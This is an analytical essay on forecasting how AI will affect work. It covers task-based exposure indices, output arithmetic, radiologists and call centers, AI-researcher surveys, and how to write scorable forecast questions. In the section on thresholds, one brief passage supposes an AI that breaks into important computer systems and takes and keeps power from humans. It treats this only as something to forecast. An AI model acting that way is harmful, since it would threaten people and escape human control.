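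Schaal wanted an index that would stay useful as AI improves, so he based it on a theory of what is hard for machines instead of on what they could do in 2025. The theory uses people as a guide to machines, but it is more than a bias because it gives a reason for doing so. That reason doesn't always hold, since recognizing faces is an ancient skill and software does it very well. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that Moravec's paradox mainly describes which problems AI researchers choose to work on.

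The agreement with Eloundou and colleagues is also weaker support than it looks, because language models supplied ratings for both studies. Pharmacy technician is probably on Schaal's list of most exposed occupations by mistake, since the weakest of his three models gave high scores to nearly every job with "technician" in its title. He also describes the relation between tacit knowledge and wages as positive in one place and negative in another, so that result is hard to use. The index ranks occupations without giving dates, so a forecaster can use it to guess who will be affected first but not when.

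### The time that remains

Suppose that machines take over 80% of the working time in a job, and that running and checking them takes no time at all. A piece of work that used to take an hour now takes the worker 12 minutes, so she can produce five times as much per hour. Faster machines can't raise this any further, because only her own 12 minutes are left. In general, if machines take over a share *a* of the working time, output per hour rises at most by a factor of

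1 / (1 − *a*).

The real gain is usually smaller. If checking the machines takes 5% of the original time, a quarter of the hour still requires human work, and output rises fourfold instead of fivefold.

When each worker produces more, an industry needs fewer workers unless its customers buy more. The last column of the table shows how much labor an industry would need if its customers bought twice as much.

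| Share of working time automated | Greatest possible output per hour | Labor needed if sales double |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.2 times as much | 168% of the original |
| 50% | 2 times | 100% |
| 80% | 5 times | 40% |
| 90% | 10 times | 20% |
| 99% | 100 times | 2% |

The first row shows the massage therapist's case if AI did all of her exposed tasks outright. Using the share of tasks instead of the share of time would put her gain at 79%, about four times the correct figure.

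*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, discusses a remark that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in May 2026: "If you automate 90 percent of the job, then everyone does the 10 percent." For everyone to keep working the same hours, though, customers would have to buy ten times as much. People might buy much more legal advice if it became cheap, but few would get ten times as many fillings. Gans accepts that Amodei's outcome is possible, but adds that lawyers may instead have less work and, later, fewer colleagues.

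### Ten steps that must all succeed

The time calculation treats the parts of a job as separate, though they often aren't. Suppose a product needs ten steps, one failure ruins it, and a machine gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All ten succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%.

If a person checks each step and fixes four out of five of the machine's mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the overall success rate rises from 60% to 90%. Her employer therefore has good reason to keep her, even though the machine gets nearly every step right.

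In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

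Better machines also make her part more valuable. Suppose machines do nine of the ten steps and she does the tenth. If each machine step succeeds 95% of the time, all nine succeed 63% of the time, so raising her own success rate by ten percentage points adds 6.3 points to the total. If each machine step succeeds 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 9.1 points. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while machines take over some of their tasks. They also conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other like this, because the scores add tasks up as if they were separate.

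Her step stays this valuable only while no machine can do it. Gans warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because her employer then has an alternative to paying her.

Some economists also doubt that bottlenecks last. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which machines improve as the economy produces more data. In this model, every task is eventually automated, even when one task is a poor substitute for another. The result depends on machines improving at every task without limit, and it describes what happens in the infinitely long run. It is a fair answer to the claim that a bottleneck will protect a job forever, but it doesn't show when that job would be automated.

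### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added, according to a fuller quotation in The New Republic, that it might take ten.

Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction that AI would learn to read scans was within Hinton's field. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do, who pays them and how many scans doctors order. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching.

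The ten years have now passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. Radiologists' training is among the longest in medicine, and the residency alone often takes five or six years, so a hospital that had taken Hinton's advice would have been short of new radiologists since about 2022.

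Part of the reason is that the software was narrower than the headlines suggested. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such programs look for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Another reason is that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists' caseloads also grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

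Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. His prediction has been more accurate on that narrower question, and the best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each woman's risk, sent high-risk images to two radiologists and the others to one, and marked suspicious areas.

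Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), doctors found cancer between screenings in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group screened without AI. That 12% difference could easily be chance, but the trial only set out to show that AI was not appreciably worse. The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, which is about what the design would produce. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that around 90% of examinations went to a single reader, so the average examination needed 1.1 readings (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) instead of two, or 45% fewer.

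The software took over much of the second reader's work, but radiologists still read every image. They may not be needed for all of the remaining work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. However, the software saved labor in Sweden because there was a second reader to replace. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so the same software might find more cancers there but save little labor.

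Even a 44% saving in reading time wouldn't remove many jobs. If a radiologist spends a third of her week reading images, cutting that time by 44% frees about 15% of her week. If her department's caseload then grows by 25%, the department needs about 7% more radiologist time than before.

In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Narayanan is puzzled that AI hasn't replaced human radiologists, since he knows of no task at which they beat it. He suggests that treating jobs as bundles of tasks may be a mistake. He suspects that most people couldn't divide their own job into well-defined tasks that add up to the whole, and that they find such a division plausible only for jobs they don't know well. He may be right, but researchers mostly test AI on reading images. Radiologists may still do better at tasks nobody has tested, such as talking a surgeon out of an unnecessary operation.

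Gans calls radiologists a canary in the coal mine. Their job seemed clearly at risk, so its survival should make us more confident about other jobs. This reasoning works only for jobs with the same protections. The survival of radiologists is weak evidence about jobs where no law requires a human signature, nobody wants more of the product, and the easy tasks can be separated from the hard ones.

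### Call centers

Call centers have few of those protections. Autor, Levy and Murnane listed repetitive customer service as routine work in 2003, and Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% chance of automation. Gupta and Kumar write that by mid-2024 AI agents were already resolving some customer requests without passing them to a person.

The economist Luis Garicano expects AI to take over fastest in jobs made up of clean tasks whose results are easy to check. As Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance summarizes his view, the price of such a task collapses once AI is good enough, unless demand, regulation or a preference for dealing with a human protects the job. Resetting a password is a good example of such a task, because it has worked if the customer can log in.

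Call centers in rich countries should lose jobs first, because where wages are high, a machine can save money even if it succeeds less often. Countries with low wages might gain jobs for a while, if companies send them the calls that still need a person. Job growth in one of these countries therefore wouldn't show that the machines had failed.

Calls are also easier to separate than a radiologist's tasks. Suppose a center gets 100 calls an hour. Sixty are simple, such as forgotten passwords, and take five minutes each. The other 40 are difficult and take 15 minutes each. The staff spend 300 minutes on the simple calls and 600 on the difficult ones. If a chatbot answers all the simple calls, it handles 60% of the calls but only a third of the work. The center can still cut a third of its staff, even though the chatbot can't handle any of the difficult calls.

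The people who keep their jobs now spend all day on the difficult calls. Economists disagree about whether such a change is good for them. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that the effect depends on which tasks the machine takes. If it takes the easy ones, the remaining job requires more expertise, so wages can rise while employment falls. Wages can fall and employment rise if it takes the hard ones, because more people can do what is left. Anyone forecasting "the effect on jobs" therefore has to specify whether they mean the number of jobs or the pay.

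### Jobs that vanish without a replacement

Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies physicians' labor markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a job won't go away until AI can do all of its tasks. This necessity premise has exceptions. Telephone operators listened to callers, worked out whom they wanted and plugged in the right cable. The automatic exchanges that replaced most of them couldn't understand speech. Instead, phone companies gave each customer a number and a dial, and callers dialed the number they wanted.

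The office equivalent might be an AI agent that completes a whole assignment. Gupta and Kumar argue that earlier forecasters were wrong to expect automation to remove tasks one at a time and leave people employed to do the rest. They imagine agents that close a company's monthly books with 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, with one person correcting the errors of fifty agents. The company would have no reason to keep its bookkeepers for the remaining 20%.

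This is a sound objection to counting tasks, but Gupta and Kumar's own forecast has similar faults. They lower an occupation's score when its task descriptions contain words such as "negotiate" or "diagnose," so a task that involves consulting clients can escape the penalty if its description uses other words. Their penalties for personal contact and physical presence also resemble Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. They calculate that 93% of 236 occupations in the San Francisco area will be at moderate risk or higher by 2030, and judges score among the highest. The judges' score is well below the threshold for high risk, and it is weak evidence of whether the public would accept a verdict from software.

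*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains more precisely how reorganizing work can push people out of tasks they do better. Suppose a report takes three steps. An AI costs almost nothing to run, and it gets the first and third steps right 95% of the time but the second only 70%. A person has to check whatever the AI hands over, at $10 per check, and the AI tries again if the work is wrong. On its own, the second step costs about $14 with AI ($10 / 0.7) and $12 with a person, so a person should do it.

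But if she does, the company has to check the AI's first and third steps separately, at about $10.50 each, and the report costs $33 in all. If the AI does all three steps and someone checks only the finished report, the expected cost is

$10 / (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ $16.

The company therefore gives the second step to the AI, although a person would do it more cheaply. The example assumes that the checker can spot a mistake from an early step by reading the finished report, and that the AI doesn't repeat the mistake on its next try. If either assumption fails, the company needs the checks between steps and perhaps the person too.

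Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on how people use Anthropic's models. AI did neighboring steps together far more often than would be expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the steps on either side. People used AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because neighboring steps may resemble each other in ways the data don't capture. The results suggest that the order of the work affects what a company automates, a factor missing from all the task-based forecasts.

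How far a company can reorganize depends on how easily it can split up a job. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, point out that employers pay for jobs, not tasks, and that some bundles of tasks are expensive to split. A radiologist who has read a patient's scan is the best person to discuss it with the surgeon, because anyone else would have to learn the case first. A call center loses much less when one agent resets passwords and another handles complaints.

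A strong bundle may protect only the senior person. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a top job can survive while the less expert job beneath it disappears. For example, a law partner who knows the client keeps her job, but the firm stops hiring juniors to summarize documents for her. This may already be happening. Schaal cites a study of job postings that found American companies adopting AI cut their early-career hiring by 22%. If that continues, companies will eventually run short of people with enough experience to replace their senior staff.

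Employers can also leave some of the work undone. The school could let parents report absences in an app, have paper delivered on a fixed schedule and replace the secretary's phone with a recorded menu. The school would then no longer need her, even though no machine would have learned to notice a crying child, and that task would fall to a teacher or go undone.

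## How the standard changes a forecast

Suppose two people agree about everything machines will be able to do in that school office each year. One predicts that the school will let the secretary go in 2029, because by then an app and a recorded menu will cover enough of her work. The other predicts that a machine will do everything she does in 2045. Their dates are 16 years apart because they are predicting different events. Published AI forecasts often differ for the same reason, though some also reflect real disagreement about the technology, and anyone who plans around them has to tell the two apart.

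### Every task or every job

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

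The surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Neither date is the middle respondent's answer, although people often call them medians. Extreme answers have some influence on the dates. If a fifth of respondents said "never," the average would reach 50% only when the other respondents' average reached 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8).

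Survey respondents expect full automation of labor (FAOL) to come much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but it should come no later. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job that consists of those tasks. FAOL might lag slightly if combining the tasks takes some further skill. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) found a much larger lag in its 2016 survey, and a large lag has appeared in every survey since.

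| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether the respondents really expected machines that could do everything better than people to go unused for several generations. It seems more likely that few of them compared the two questions.

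### Where the gap might come from

If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is phrased. The survey contains another clear example. Half of the respondents estimated how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away and the second group put it 17 years away, although both had read the same definition.

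In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list several other possible explanations. One is that respondents might have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks. Respondents' other answers count against this. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, well before their date for HLMI. When asked to name one of the last occupations that would become automatable, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics.

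Only the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. That difference could explain the whole gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) only if respondents thought disruption very likely. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If they gave FAOL a 20% chance by then, they would have to expect a 60% chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent it (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). That would be a pessimistic view for a group in which most people had seen progress in their own field speed up.

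Some respondents may also have estimated when the machines would be adopted, despite the instruction not to. The mistake is easy to make. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents the opposite. Language models wrote most of that report's first draft and people checked it, and neither caught the misreading.

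The order of the questions might matter too. Before they reached FAOL, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, also asked people about both occupations and HLMI, but he used different questions and a different group of experts, so his survey can't isolate the effect of order. A better test would be to have a random half of one group think through the occupations before they estimate when HLMI will arrive.

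When asked about single occupations, respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable before HLMI, but surgeons and AI researchers after it. So the gap doesn't come only from the difficulty of covering every last occupation, since it also appears for some single occupations, including the respondents' own. These answers fit Narayanan's suspicion that people see a job as a bundle of tasks only when they don't know it well.

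They may also fit the necessity premise. Respondents may read "every task" as a list but picture a person, with everything that person knows and feels, when they read "surgeon". They may then ask whether a machine could *be* a surgeon instead of whether it could get a surgeon's results. This is a guess, because Grace and colleagues didn't ask respondents to explain their dates.

Whatever the cause, it would be a mistake to quote either date alone as what AI researchers believe, because the same profession gave both in the same month. The researchers were also wrong about some of the technology. They expected machines to need another 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later.

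Even the abbreviation "HLMI" has no fixed meaning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) uses it for *human*-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. A machine could meet that standard while failing one task in twelve, which the 2023 survey's definition of HLMI does not allow.

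### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May answers to a question about AGI. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labor. AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel agree that it has.

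The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. The superforecasters' date matches the 2023 survey's date for HLMI only by coincidence, because HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, and its date isn't conditional on arrival this century.

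Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, give much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher," roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks and so be able to automate all white-collar work.

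| Forecast | Whom the machines must beat | At what work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 survey | Human workers | Every task | 50% by 2047 |
| FAOL, 2023 survey | Human workers | Every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professionals | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
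| Lifland and colleagues, AI researcher | A team of the best human researchers | AI research | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, all experts | Top experts | Virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

### Telling definitions from beliefs

Changing the standard can change a forecast even when the forecaster stays the same. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts the time horizon of AI at the end of 2026 on software tasks that need few new ideas and are easy to check. The forecast is years to decades of human work at 50% reliability, but more like hours or days at 90%. One person made both predictions about the same machines on the same date, so the difference comes entirely from the standard.

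A forecast can also change when the definition stays fixed and the forecaster's beliefs change. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

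A small disagreement about whether successive doublings get faster or slower can change a forecast by years. Suppose the horizon has to double 20 more times and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the total is about 6.7 years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is about 2.9 years, and if each takes 10% more, it is about 19 years. The shortest and longest forecasts differ by about 16 years, even though all three use the same definition, present horizon and next doubling time.

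The forecasts from 2026 differ in both ways. The AI Futures Project's date for an AI researcher and the panel's date for AGI could both be right, because the first concerns one occupation and the second concerns every mainly non-physical one. But the project's other forecast has nearly the same target as the panel's, and is stricter about quality. It gives at least a 35% chance of reaching that target before 2028, while the panel's experts give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The panel's question adds a cost limit and a vote, which might delay its date by a few years. It is hard to see how they could delay it by decades, so most of this gap must come from different beliefs.

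Some of the gap between the forecasts may come from a difference in evidence. The panel answered in the spring. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates in November, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. Three months earlier, the project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a contribution from AI by then. But the new dates depend heavily on a rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

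The panel has also been too cautious about at least one short-term question. Its experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This is only a weak reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are also too late, because success on software tasks is a small part of what its definition of AGI requires.

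Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI forecasts in general. They found that unclear definitions explain some of the disagreement, but people with similar training in the same organization still draw very different conclusions from the same data. Better definitions would show what these people disagree about, but wouldn't make them agree.

### Thresholds that matter more than "human-level"

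Some people think forecasters should stop asking about human-level AI. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, a forum post, argues that the phrase suggests a single scale of ability with an important line on it, when a dangerous AI wouldn't need to be a great composer or art historian. A broader version of the argument starts from the consequences people care about, such as faster research, economic upheaval, or machines taking power from humans. Each has its own requirements, which a machine might meet by being strong enough at some skills to make up for others it lacks, as Deep Blue's search made up for its lack of general intelligence.

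In research, for example, good scientists have taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. A machine without taste might make up for it by trying every promising idea at once, but this works only if trials are cheap. Suppose one in two of a scientist's ideas succeeds, compared with one in twenty of the machine's. If each trial costs $100, the machine spends $2,000 per success to her $200, and may still be the better choice. If each trial costs $1 million in computing, the machine spends $20 million per success to her $2 million, so the laboratory will want to keep the scientist.

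Human-level ability might not be *sufficient* for faster research either. A machine exactly as good as one researcher adds the work of one researcher. A large speedup would have to come from advantages machines already have over people, such as how cheaply a company can run thousands of copies.

AI could also reach the other thresholds without matching every human ability. Machines that could do only 80% of jobs would transform the economy, yet they would fail any test that requires all human abilities. A machine that could break into important computer systems by itself might be able to threaten people even if it couldn't fold a shirt. It is unclear which other skills it would need to take and keep power, and that question deserves a separate forecast.

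The best reply to this argument is that research has bottlenecks, and people who make the argument accept it. As long as some part of research needs a person, that part limits how fast research can go, so the most dramatic acceleration may have to wait until machines can do everything a researcher does. The human standard would then correctly identify when that acceleration could begin, at least for research.

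But AI can bring that moment closer by speeding up research before it can do the whole job. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report, five years of work takes about three. Forecasts are very sensitive to this effect. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in large part because its estimates of AI speedups before that point were smaller. When METR's report suggested that the speedups were larger than expected, the forecast dates moved earlier again. Bottlenecks limit the final speed of research, but a forecaster who ignores these earlier speedups may get the date badly wrong.

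Faster research might not change the economy much. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI reached certain levels of ability in AI research. METR set up the survey because people disagree about whether such abilities would transform the economy. Someone who wants to know about wages is therefore better off asking about them directly than inferring them from a forecast of when AI will automate its own development.

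"Human-level" is still a useful term because it is short and widely understood, which helps in a conversation or a speech to lawmakers. One commenter on the forum post defended it as a name for hypothetical systems that are neither clearly below people nor clearly above them overall. The term can also help set a latest date in a forecast. If machines that can do everything people do would be enough to transform the economy, then a transformation becomes possible by the time they arrive, and perhaps long before.

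The comments also show that people who forecast the same date for "human-level AI" may be predicting quite different things. One reader thought the phrase meant the average person, and another thought it covered anyone above the bottom 10%. A third mentioned a forecasting question about human-machine parity with a standard so high that the reader doubted meeting it, despite having a physics degree from a leading university.

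### Writing a question that can be scored

"AI will never replace translators" has the same problem, and it also lacks a date. To turn a claim like this into a forecast, someone has to settle six things:

1. The outcome, with a deadline. "Replace" might mean that software translates as well as people, that agencies stop paying people to translate, or that few people still earn a living from it.
2. The quality, including which people set the standard. One milestone in the 2023 survey was to translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but has no skill at translation. A tourist might be happy with that, but a publisher wouldn't.
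3. The cost, including the cost of checking. The Forecasting Research Institute lets the machine cost five times as much as a person, while HLMI requires it to be cheaper.
4. The help the machine may have, such as a glossary, several attempts or a human editor. HLMI requires "unaided" machines.
5. The judge. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the decision to a vote of its panel, which settles borderline cases but means that forecasters have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the technology. A measurement avoids this if it corresponds to the outcome. Lifland and colleagues admit that it is unclear what time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder.
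6. The result that would count against the forecast. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to decide later that the machine wasn't really translating.

The claim about translators can then become three questions:

1. *By the end of 2028, will a commercial system translate as well as professionals?* A testing group pays qualified translators to put 300 unpublished English passages into German, a third each from contracts, news stories and novels. The system translates each passage once, without human help, for at most a tenth of the price. Three German editors compare each pair of translations without knowing which is which. The answer is yes if the system wins at least half of the comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win, and no if it wins fewer.
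2. *In 2029, will large agencies deliver most of their translations without human work?* An auditor examines 500 randomly chosen jobs from each of the world's ten largest translation agencies. The answer is yes if no person translated, edited or checked the text in more than half of the jobs, and customers rejected those jobs no more often than the rest. Otherwise it is no. The question needs no cost limit, because the agencies pay the costs themselves and have reason to keep them low.
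3. *In 2031, will the United States have less than half as many translators and interpreters as in 2025?* The judge is the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which includes freelancers. The answer is no if the number is half or more. The question sets no standard of quality and no limit on cost or help, because it counts people instead of testing machines.

One person could reasonably answer 85%, 50% and 10%. These answers are compatible because software could match professionals on short passages while agencies keep human editors for legal reasons, and cheaper translation could lead customers to order much more of it. A yes to the third question wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, since a recession or tighter immigration rules could also reduce the number of translators.

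Forecasters often score such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives the third question 10% scores 0.01 if the answer is no and 0.81 if it is yes. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. "Never" amounts to 0% on every date, which scores 0 each time the answer is no and 1, the worst possible score, if it is ever yes.

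The questions also help assess claims about what machines lack. If a translator says that software can't replace her because it has never been homesick, a forecaster can ask her which of the three probabilities this should lower, and by how much. If she thinks homesickness matters only for translating novels, the testing group can report the 100 passages from novels separately, and she can give a numerical forecast for those.
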